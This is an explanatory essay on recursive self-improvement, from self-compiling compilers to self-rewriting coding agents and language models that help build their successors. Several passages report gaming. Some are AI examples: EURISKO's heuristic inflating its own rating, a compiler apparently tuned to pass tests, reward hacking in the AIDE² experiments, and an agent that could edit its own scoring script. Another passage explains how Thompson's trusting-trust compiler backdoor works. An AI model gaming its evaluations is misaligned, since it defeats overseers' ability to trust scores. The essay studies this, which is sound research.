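A compiler that compiles itself stops improving after one round, and a simple proof shows why. Language models that train on their own output also tend to gain less with each round, for reasons researchers only partly understand.

A *compiler* is a program that translates source code, the text that programmers write, into instructions that a processor can carry out. Most compilers also optimise the result, for example by removing calculations whose results are never used, so that the program gives the same answers in less time. Since a compiler is itself a program, an optimising compiler can speed itself up by compiling its own source code.

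### Building the first one

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need some other way to run it the first time. For Lisp, a programming language developed at MIT in the late 1950s, they used an *interpreter*, a program that carries out source code directly instead of translating it. The interpreter ran the compiler, which translated its own source code into machine instructions. The translated compiler could then run without the interpreter. This procedure is called *bootstrapping*.

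An unsigned memo, *The Compiler in LISP* (1959), contains an early plan for a compiler that compiles itself. Its author chose Lisp over assembly language, a notation close to machine instructions, because major changes were easier to make in Lisp. In notes on the history of the Lisp compiler, Blair recalls that the project apparently dropped a compiler written in Lisp because one that Robert Brayton was writing in assembly language would obviously be faster. Brayton's compiler worked by 1960 but became hard to maintain after he left. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin then wrote a new one in Lisp, which Olsen, in *The First Lisp Compiler*, dates to around 1961, and it had compiled itself by 1962.

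Once a language has a compiler, that compiler can take over the interpreter's role. People who build GCC, a widely used free compiler, normally build it three times from the same source code:

1. The compiler already on the machine translates the source into stage 1.
2. Stage 1 translates the same source into stage 2.
3. Stage 2 translates the same source into stage 3.

Stages 2 and 3 should be identical. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the compiler should produce the same files "regardless of how it itself was compiled". If the two stages differ, stage 2 has probably translated the source incorrectly, which GCC's installation instructions call a potentially serious bug.

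### Why the second round adds nothing

Write *S* for the source code and *C*(*S*) for the program that a compiler *C* produces from it. Then

stage 2 = stage1(*S*) and stage 3 = stage2(*S*).

Stages 1 and 2 consist of different machine instructions, because different compilers produced them. But both carry out the procedure that *S* describes, so they produce the same output when each compiles *S*. This holds if the compilers work correctly and nothing else, such as a random choice or a time limit, affects their output.

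Suppose programmers add an optimiser that cuts every program's running time by 20 percent. They then time each build of the compiler on the same job.

| Build | Compiler that produced it | Time on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Old compiler | 100 seconds |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1 | 80 seconds |
| Stage 3 | Stage 2 | 80 seconds |

Stage 1 contains the new optimiser but runs no faster, because the old compiler produced its instructions. Stage 2 takes 20 percent less time because stage 1 compiled it. Stage 3 is the same program as stage 2, and any later build would be too, because each build starts again from the same source code. The 20 percent cut therefore applies only once, and stage 3 does not get down to 64 seconds.

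A compiler's source code determines what it does, and recompiling the compiler with itself changes only its speed. It reaches a fixed point after one round, so recompiling it again brings no further improvement. The compiler therefore shows a task gain but no recursive gain.

The rule that the source determines what a compiler does has one exception, which Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He imagined a compiler with two secret additions. The first inserts a hidden password when the compiler compiles the Unix login program. The second inserts both additions when it compiles its own source code. After compiling this version once, an attacker can delete the additions from the source, and every later build will still contain them. Comparing stages 2 and 3 does not expose the additions, because both stages are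 corrupt in the same way. The clean source therefore has two fixed points, an honest compiler and a corrupt one, and the compiler used for the first build determines which of them results. This means a successor can inherit a property that does not appear in its source.

### Measured gains from self-builds

A compiler can gain more from compiling itself if it receives new information. In *profile-guided optimisation*, programmers build a version of the compiler that counts how often each part of its code runs. They run this version on a typical job, often compiling the compiler itself, and then rebuild the compiler using the counts, so that the optimiser can favour the parts that run most often.

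GCC's instructions report a speed-up of about 7 percent from this method, measured on an old version. Clang, the C and C++ compiler of the LLVM project, has gained more. In LLVM's *Optimizing Clang*, an ordinary build of Clang 7 took 253 seconds to compile Clang. Using a profile and optimising across the program's separate files reduced this to 203 seconds. The tool BOLT then reduced it to 180 seconds by rearranging the finished machine code so that instructions that often run together are stored together.

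BOLT reduced the number of instructions Clang executed by only 0.3 percent. But the processor had to fetch instructions from slower memory about a third less often, so it spent less time waiting and Clang ran faster.

The size of the gain depends on the compiler and the machine. In *BOLT*, Panchenko, Auler and colleagues found that the full set of techniques made Clang 49.4 percent faster at compiling itself, cutting the time by about a third. GCC became 24.4 percent faster with a profile and BOLT. In *BOLT'ed Clang*, Yakubova and Meijer (2025) measured a 27 percent speed-up for Clang 20 on ARM processors.

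Additional profiles quickly become less useful. In LLVM's test, BOLT with a profile from compiling Clang cut the time to compile the MySQL database server from 136 to 126 seconds. Adding a profile from compiling MySQL itself saved only one more second. Yakubova and Meijer gained less than 2 percent on Clang 20 by adding profiles from other programs. Repeating the whole procedure on the same job should not help much either, because the counts depend mainly on the compiler's source and the job, which haven't changed.

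### Proebsting's estimate

Larger gains require new source code, and compiler research has produced such gains slowly. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4 percent a year, as Scott recounts in *On Proebsting's Law*. Over that period, the number of components on a chip would grow 512-fold if it doubled every two years.

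Even this estimate may be too high for some programs. A 2022 blog post with the same title as Scott's report, *On Proebsting's Law*, compares two versions of LLVM released about ten years apart. At Proebsting's rate, programs compiled with the newer version should run about 50 percent faster. In an informal test on one graphics library, most ran only 10 to 20 percent faster, though experts had already tuned the library by hand, which left the compiler less to improve.

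The newer version was better at its task, but it also took more than twice as long to compile the library with optimisation turned on. If it also takes twice as long to compile its own source, a 10 to 20 percent speed-up from self-compilation would offset only a small part of the slowdown.

Proebsting suggested that programming language research might do better to concentrate on programmers' productivity. Making programmers more productive is also how a compiler can help most with its own successor. The tutorial *Compiler Quest* starts with a compiler for a language so unpleasant that its author can bear to write only a few improvements in it. Recompiling gives the author a slightly better language, which makes the next improvements easier to write.

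The compiler alone stops improving after one round, but the compiler and its programmer together may keep improving over several, since each version reduces the work needed for the next. The Lisp project provides some evidence of these combined gains, because its programmers found that a better language made changes easier. But nobody measured how much work each version saved, and the programmers were also gaining experience.

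### The compiler in the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether a self-improving AI could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. The debate was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected that such an AI might, but he gave the compiler as an example of self-improvement that would not be enough, arguing in *Recursion, Magic* (2008) that a compiler's improvements to itself "do not improve its ability to improve itself".

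He also considered an exception, a compiler that searches for optimisations until it reaches a time limit. A faster version could search further within the limit, so its output would change. Suppose the first round makes it 20 percent faster, and searching 20 percent more finds 20 percent more speed-up. The second round then brings the total to 24 percent, the third brings it to 24.8 percent, and the total never exceeds 25 percent.

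More generally, if the first round produces a speed-up of *a*, the total approaches

*a* / (1 − *a*)

as long as *a* is below 1. A first round of 50 percent would lead to a total of 100 percent. A first round that doubled the compiler's speed would lead to growth without limit. The calculation assumes that twice as much searching finds twice as much speed-up, which Yudkowsky called unrealistic. In practice the search would probably find the easy optimisations first, so the limit would be lower.

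*Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares the self-optimising compiler to someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year. The person's income rises once, to $100,500. For it to grow exponentially, the person would have to keep reinvesting the payments.

Hanson replied that things can encourage each other's growth in a loop without growth accelerating, and that Yudkowsky's model left out factors that even the simplest economic growth models include. This does not affect the conclusion about compilers, which follows from how they work, but it makes compilers harder to use as a dividing line, because many real processes lie somewhere between a single bond and full reinvestment.

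Yudkowsky proposed testing such cases by giving a system much better tools and seeing whether its rate of improvement changes. He guessed that if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had to use ten-year-old computers, the time it took chips to double in power would barely change, perhaps from 18 months to 19. A former Intel employee disagreed in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, saying that engineers relied heavily on simulations. The employee guessed that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster, although physical experiments would take as long as before. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not known how much the engineers depended on simulation.

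An ordinary compiler fails this test because a faster computer only makes it produce the same output sooner. An AI system that speeds up its own software without proposing anything new is similar, since it gives the same answers in less time. The analogy fits less well if people use the time saved to run more experiments, as they might when AlphaEvolve finds faster code for training the model it runs on.

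The analogy fails for a designer that can write new source code, because the proof that stages 2 and 3 match depends on *S* staying the same. If a system replaces *S* with a better program, and that program can write a better one still, the proof shows neither that the process must stop nor that it will continue. Yudkowsky's next example was EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that could change its own rules for making changes, and it also stopped improving.

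### A C compiler written by Claude

In early 2026, Carlini had 16 AI agents write a compiler for the programming language C, as he describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. They worked in parallel for two weeks and produced 100,000 lines of code, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites, but it still relied on GCC for some steps.

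The designer here was a language model, a different kind of system from the compiler it produced. Earlier models in the same series did worse. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. People at Anthropic trained the later, better models, and the compilers played no part in that training.

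People also supplied much of what the agents needed. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and feedback, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are faulty. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he could use GCC as a reference because it was already a correct compiler. A program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the new compiler had made an error in the selected files, so each agent could look for a different bug.

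Human work also shaped the design. The agents had no internet access, but Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, concluded from the code that the model had learned from both LLVM and GCC. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he calls the compiler a competent textbook implementation and writes that he sees "nothing novel" in it. He also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests, and doubted that it would work well on programs outside those tests. This supports the view that systems can improve only as far as the improvement can be checked, though the evidence covers only one model in February 2026.

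The compiler cannot compile itself, because the agents wrote it in Rust and it compiles only C. It also would not be much use for speeding up Claude's own software, because the programs it produced, even with all its optimisations on, ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with optimisation off. To benefit from its own work, Claude would have to improve something it depends on, such as its training or the software that runs it.

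## Agents that rewrite their own code

The proof that a compiler gains nothing from compiling itself a second time does not apply to programs that rewrite their own source code, so only experiments can show whether each version of such a program is better than the last at making the next one.

### EURISKO and learned optimizers

Douglas Lenat built EURISKO at Stanford around 1980. It used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to propose new ideas and rate them. It stored heuristics in the same form as everything else it worked on, so heuristics could also rewrite heuristics. In 1981 and 1982 it won a national tournament of the war game Traveller with fleets that no human player had thought of. But Lenat regularly reviewed its results and discarded the bad ones, and he credited himself with about 60 percent of the first victory, so the wins don't show whether EURISKO's later heuristics were better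 at producing new ones. One heuristic reached nearly the highest possible rating, but only by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

In 2021 Luke Metz and colleagues used *optimizers*, the rules that adjust a neural network's parameters during training, to train one another. Each optimizer was itself a small neural network that started out random, and the researchers repeatedly replaced the worse ones with copies of the better ones. Progress was slow at first and then sped up, because better optimizers were also better at training optimizers. This is a feedback loop, but random optimizers are so bad that almost any change helps, so early acceleration is weak evidence about what happens later.

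Language models made it much easier to change a program without breaking it. In 2024 Eric Zelikman, who had also led the work on STaR, and three colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). It starts with a short program that asks a language model to improve a piece of code, then runs that program on its own source. Like the systems that followed, STOP edits only the *harness*, the code around a language model that controls its prompts, memory, tools and search. The model's parameters stay the same. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, point out that STOP's tests covered only algorithmic puzzles.

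### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with programming tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, a simple harness that lets the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
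2. **Diagnose a weakness.** A language model reads the parent's code and the record of its work on a test task, then describes one general improvement.
3. **Edit.** The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test.** The child attempts a set of programming tasks. It enters the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

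The tasks came from SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix reported problems in real software projects and the projects' own tests check the fixes. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks, up from 20 percent. Its edits to its own code were sensible but ordinary. For example, they let it view and replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

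Keeping weaker agents was useful. Twice in the best agent's lineage, a child scored lower than its parent but had descendants that outperformed every earlier agent. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest version, one bad edit made all later edits harder.

The gain extended to tasks that had not guided the search. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent. The gain also carried over to other models, though its size varied. The new harness raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 23.0 to 33.0 percent with OpenAI's o3-mini.

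These results are all task gains. The evidence for a recursive gain comes from a control experiment in which the starting agent made every edit, including edits to its descendants. Scores in the control rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving, which suggests that the later agents were better editors. However, the two versions were matched on rounds but not on computing, so later agents may have used more computing for each edit.

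#### A second coding agent and its limits

Robeyns and colleagues built a similar system, SICA, in which the best version so far does the next round of editing. Its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 to 53 percent over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in total. Progress was uneven, with version 13 scoring 27 percent and version 14 scoring 53 percent.

SICA improved much less on tasks the model already did well. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, o3-mini scored 87 and 79 percent by itself, while the starting agent built around it averaged 76 percent and hardly improved. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added steps interrupted the model's own reasoning. A better harness helps a model use its abilities, so it adds less when the model already uses them well.

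Later systems have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system by Liu and colleagues that solved 78.3 percent of a 60-task version of SWE-bench. But that system used a newer model, so the score can't show that its way of rewriting agents is better.

Self-editing also has a theoretical limit, similar to the program-length bound. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the Darwin Gödel Machine's frozen model, code repositories and test feedback as outside resources. As long as these stay fixed, one unchanging program with access to them could simulate the whole process, including every rewrite. Self-editing therefore cannot solve a problem that no program with those resources could solve. It can still make solutions much faster to find, which is the kind of improvement recursive gain refers to.

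### Why the best performer is not always the best parent

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself, since both involve editing code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44 in runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, so an agent's score explained at most about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

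The link between an agent's score and its children's scores is surprisingly weak. Children inherit most of their parent's code, so high-scoring parents should tend to have high-scoring children even if they are no better at editing code. Part of the weakness arises because scores on a few dozen tasks are imprecise. But an agent can also be good at fixing other people's software and bad at working out what is wrong with its own.

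The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent by the combined pass rate of the agent and its descendants on all the tasks they have attempted. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent X passes 30, and its three descendants pass 28, 29 and 27. Agent Y passes only 24, but its descendants pass 30, 33 and 36. The machine is more likely to choose Y as the next parent, because Y's combined pass rate is 51 percent and X's is 47.5 percent. The combined pass rate correlated with the best later score at 0.78 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot, after the researchers had removed the results that would have made the comparison circular.

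In a comparison on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley machine, the Darwin machine and SICA all started from the same agent, which solved 40 percent of the tasks. After 800 task attempts, the Huxley machine's best agent solved 56.7 percent, compared with 53.3 percent for the Darwin machine's and 50.0 percent for SICA's, although SICA broke down partway through. The Huxley machine's lead over the Darwin machine was only two tasks, but it used less than half the processor time (517 hours instead of 1,231), partly because it ran edits and tests in parallel.

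Wang and colleagues also ran a longer search and tested the winning agent on 207 held-out tasks. Using the same model, it solved 40.1 percent, the starting agent 34.8 percent, and SWE-agent, a leading human-designed harness, 39.6 percent. The improvement over the starting agent is clear enough, but the winning agent solved only one more task than SWE-agent.

### Hyperagents and imp@50

The Darwin machine's second step, the diagnosis, uses a fixed prompt that people wrote for programming tasks. This limits the machine outside programming, where being better at a task, such as writing poetry, may not make an agent better at editing code.

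*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the fixed prompt. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and an improver that edits the program. Since the improver is part of the program, it can also rewrite itself. The researchers ran the system for 100 rounds on two unrelated tasks, predicting whether AI conferences had accepted a paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. On held-out tests, the score for predicting acceptance rose from 0 to 0.71 and the robot score from 0.06 to 0.37. When the first improver made all the edits, the final scores were only 0 and 0.21.

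The improvers developed useful habits, such as recording every version's results and writing notes on what had worked. In its notes, one improver described version 55 as accurate but too harsh on papers, version 64 as better balanced, and version 66 as a failure that accepted 94 percent of them. Another improver added a check for predictions that were nearly always the same. The check caught a version that accepted 99 percent of papers and was right only 49 percent of the time, and later edits raised its accuracy to 63 percent.

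#### Measuring the improver by itself

To find out whether such habits make a better improver in general, Zhang and colleagues defined a measure called imp@*k*:

imp@*k* = score of the best agent produced in *k* rounds − score of the starting agent.

The improver stays fixed during those rounds, so the measure captures how well it improves task agents, not itself. The researchers use one set of tasks to select the best agent and another to calculate the gain.

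The researchers measured imp@50 on grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems, a task none of the agents had worked on before. They then transferred different parts of the hyperagents from the earlier runs, running each combination five times.

| Transferred part | Gain in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
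| Improver | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Each of the five runs with the transferred improver beat all five runs that had neither the improver nor the transferred task agent. If the improver made no difference, this would happen only once in 252 times. The task agent contributed little by itself, so the transfer mainly carried over skill at redesign. No other experiment on self-rewriting agents gives such direct evidence of a recursive gain.

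The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, not because the underlying model couldn't grade. With four possible grades, correctly formatted random guesses would score about 0.25. Some of the 0.62 therefore measures whether an improver notices and fixes a formatting fault, which is useful but only needs to be done once.

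The advantage also faded in a longer experiment, in which hyperagents could rewrite their improvers as they went. After 200 rounds, those that began with the transferred improvements scored 0.640 and those from scratch scored 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the head start led to a better final result. Zhang and colleagues report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks stay the same.

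They also tried a stronger starting point, a human-written grader that scored 0.670. With a transferred improver, the system raised the score to 0.700 after 200 rounds, or three more correct grades out of 100. A matching run with the original improver would show how much of this gain depended on the transfer.

The imp@50 metric counts rounds, but the amount of computing an improver uses in each round can vary, up to a time limit. Under Sunehag's criterion, a gain is recursive only if the same improvement takes less work, so the test needs a budget for computing as well as for rounds.

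### AIDE² and its ignition test

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the idea to agents that do AI research. AIDE², their system at the company Weco AI, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed budget to improve some code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the research agent's average score on tests that the research agent cannot see.

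In the main run, the outer agent made 99 proposals in eight days, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

Choosing the highest of many noisy grades exaggerates the improvement, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the run.

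| Benchmark | Starting agent | After proposal 47 | After proposal 85 | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions, percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench (research code, percent improvement) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

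The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the run. But most of the gain had come by proposal 47, and the last two accepted rewrites brought a clear improvement only on programming contests.

The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far and put its entire history into most prompts. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and regularly tried a new strategy on the best solution. It also replaced the history with a short summary, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for other work. On ALE-Bench, the inexpensive model Gemini 3 Flash scored higher with the final agent's harness than the much stronger Claude Fable 5 did with the starting agent's. On MLE-Bench, the final agent's harness made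 no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

#### Less reward hacking

Selecting agents by their scores could favor agents that cheat, so Srikanth and colleagues tested for this by having the agents speed up small programs for graphics processors. They counted a result as reward hacking if a program looked faster when they timed it alone but lost more than half of that speed-up, or crashed, when they used it to train a real model. The rate fell from 55 percent for the starting agent to 32 percent for the final one, compared with 39 percent for the human-engineered agent.

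These percentages represent 21, 12 and 15 failures out of only 38 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging, but the difference between 12 and 15 could easily be chance. The definition also counts programs that fail in real use without any attempt to exploit the timing test.

Keeping the selection tests hidden probably helped. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current agent on the scores the agents could see, so the system might have accepted them without the hidden tests. One rewrite also repaired a scoring script that failed on every test case whenever one failed. The change was harmless, but it means the agent's code could affect its own evaluation, and a later rewrite might use this to inflate its score.

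#### Testing the agent as a designer

In the main run, the human-engineered agent did all the rewriting. The research agent got better at research, but none of its improvements fed back into the rewriting process. Despite the paper's title, the main run therefore shows improvement only at the research task.

The researchers used what they call the *ignition test* to check whether an improved agent drives the outer loop better than the agent that produced it. They had the agent from proposal 47 rewrite a copy of itself for 50 steps. For comparison, the human-engineered agent rewrote the same starting code, also for 50 steps. They ran each version three times, and the average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one.

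The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-engineered agent after about 40, which may mean that the improved agent learned faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, though, because each agent had only three runs. The improved agent did not do obviously worse than the human-engineered one, which engineers had refined for two years.

The ignition test also requires more than a recursive gain, which only means that an agent beats its own predecessor. For the agent from proposal 47, that predecessor was the version accepted at proposal 39. The researchers did not try that version, or the simple starting agent, in the outer loop. Either might do much worse there, which would mean the rewrites had produced a recursive gain that the test could not detect.

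#### Why noise makes the test expensive

Chance affects the results at several levels. A research agent may find a good idea in one run and miss it in the next, and scoring the same solution twice can give different results. If a mediocre rewrite gets a lucky grade, it becomes the version that all later rewrites have to beat, and the system may then reject real improvements. A whole run of the outer loop contains thousands of smaller steps but gives only one final grade to compare.

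Suppose final grades typically vary by 0.01 from run to run, and the improved agent is really better by 0.005. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 63 runs of each version. If each run has 50 steps and takes four days, half as long as the main run, the 126 runs would take 504 days of running time. Researchers could do many runs at once, but they would still have to pay for all of them.

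### What the systems cannot change

The systems differ in which code they rewrite and what does the rewriting.

| System | Code that changes | What edits it |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | Coding agent | The best version so far |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agent | The chosen parent, following a fixed diagnosis step |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Coding agent | The chosen parent |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and improver | The chosen parent's improver |
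| AIDE², main run | Research agent | The human-engineered agent |

In all of them, people decide the following:

- **The language model.** Its parameters do not change, although it does most of the thinking.
- **The tasks and the scoring.** A partial exception is the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops a reviewer together with its coding agent. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains that the reviewer provides extra feedback before the full set of tests.
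- **The outer procedure.** This includes how many rounds to run, which versions to keep and, in nearly every experiment, how to choose the next parent.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially picked them at random. The agents repeatedly reinvented a well-known formula that balances good performers against neglected ones. Their average test score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the human-written rule, though the differences were not significant.

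People have good reasons to keep these parts fixed. If an agent could change its own tests, its scores would be meaningless. But keeping them fixed also means that the results provide little evidence about what would happen if the model improved too. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that some systems have become better at producing further updates in limited settings, but none has been shown to accelerate reliably.

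### A test over several generations

Hyperagents showed that one improver can be better than another. To find out whether the gains continue, researchers could save four improvers from different stages of the same run and have each of them improve the same task agent, with these conditions:

- The task agent already works and gives its answers in the right format, so that repairing one obvious fault cannot produce most of the gain.
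- Every improver uses the same language model and the same computing budget, and has no notes about the new tasks.
- The tasks come from a field that played no part in the original run, and a separate set of them measures the gain.
- Each improver gets 20 runs.

In the imp@50 experiment, the gains from the transferred improver varied by about 0.045 from run to run. If the new experiment were equally noisy, 20 runs each would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.04 between two improvers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 50 rounds on the grading task use about 22 million tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. All 80 runs would then use about 1.8 billion tokens, somewhat less than the total for the five methods in their main comparison if each used as many as they estimate for hyperagents. A group that has already done this kind of work could therefore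 run the experiment.

Luo and colleagues also require the improver to use what it has gained to help produce its own next improvement. Testing this would mean having each of the four work on its own code as well.

If each improver needed less computing than the one before to achieve the same gain, in both parts of the experiment, that would be strong evidence that better designers keep producing even better designers. If the second improver beat the first but the third and fourth did no better than the second, the system more likely had learned a few good habits, such as keeping records and checking the format of its answers, and then run out of easy ones to learn.

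## Language models at work on their successors

The agents that rewrote their own code left the underlying language model unchanged. AI companies replace that model regularly, and their current models do much of the work on the next one. These models write most of the code and run a growing share of the experiments, but they do much less to choose between ideas. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies, which have the best data but also a stake in how people interpret it.

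### Code

Claude wrote only a few percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

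Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned someone to that job for four years, so the fixes didn't free up four years of anyone's time.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds a stronger reading very unlikely, namely that AI helps as much as if every employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in one.

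Claude also reviews code before engineers merge it. Anthropic calculated that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But those bugs were in code that the company says its engineers wrote, so the result is weaker evidence of how well Claude catches its own mistakes.

### Kernels and chips

A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Training repeats these operations an enormous number of times, so companies work hard to make kernels fast.

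Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It improves programs through an evolutionary search in which Gemini models propose the changes. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Alexander Novikov and colleagues applied it to a kernel used in training Gemini. The kernel splits each multiplication into blocks that fit the chip's fast memory, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the blocks. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average with the new rule than with the one engineers had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

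Amdahl's law explains why the second figure is so much smaller, since the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. If a kernel takes up a share *f* of that time and becomes *s* times as fast, the share of total time saved is

*f* (1 − 1/*s*).

With *s* = 1.23, the kernel takes 19 percent less time. For this to save 1 percent of the total time, the kernel's original share of it, *f*, must be about 5 percent. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore save only about 5 percent.

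Gemini helped speed up the training of Gemini, and the search took days, while engineers would have needed months. But as with a self-compiled compiler, the speed-up by itself does not make the next Gemini any better at finding kernels. Such gains are also limited, because a kernel cannot improve further once it runs as fast as the hardware allows, as Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI4AI-Bench*.

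AlphaEvolve also made a small contribution to chip design by finding unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. The chip's designers confirmed that removing them was safe, although standard design software found the same saving at a later stage. AlphaChip, an older Google system that uses reinforcement learning and is not a language model, has arranged blocks of circuitry on several generations of these chips. Outside researchers have disputed whether it beats conventional layout software, and Google objects that they did not train it properly before testing it.

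### Experiments

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. The sped-up code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The starting code evidently left a lot of room for improvement, unlike the kernel that Google's engineers had already tuned. Anthropic therefore warns against expecting a 52-fold speed-up in real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. The human figure is less informative because it doesn't show how far a researcher would get in a month.

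OpenAI measured agents on its researchers' own tasks in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. It estimated how long each task would take a person and how often agents finished without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
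| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied greatly by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stayed at 60 percent on easy tasks and 20 percent on hard ones. Their overall rate would still rise from 23 to 46 percent if the share of easy tasks grew from about 8 to 65 percent. A shift that large seems unlikely to have gone unnoticed, so better agents probably explain much of the rise. The mix may even have shifted toward harder tasks, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the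 year went on.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the November data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. By extrapolation from benchmarks, the best models in September should have managed 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

The gap is real, but the ratio could easily change. On OpenAI's tasks, success fell only from 46 to 35 percent when the work got twice as long. If length matters so little, a small change in overall reliability can move the task length at which the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time from minutes to hours. The weak effect of length also suggests that many failures have other causes, such as vague instructions or missing facts about the company. Benchmarks mostly leave out these problems because their tasks need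 answers that a program can score.

#### Agents on the weak-to-strong problem

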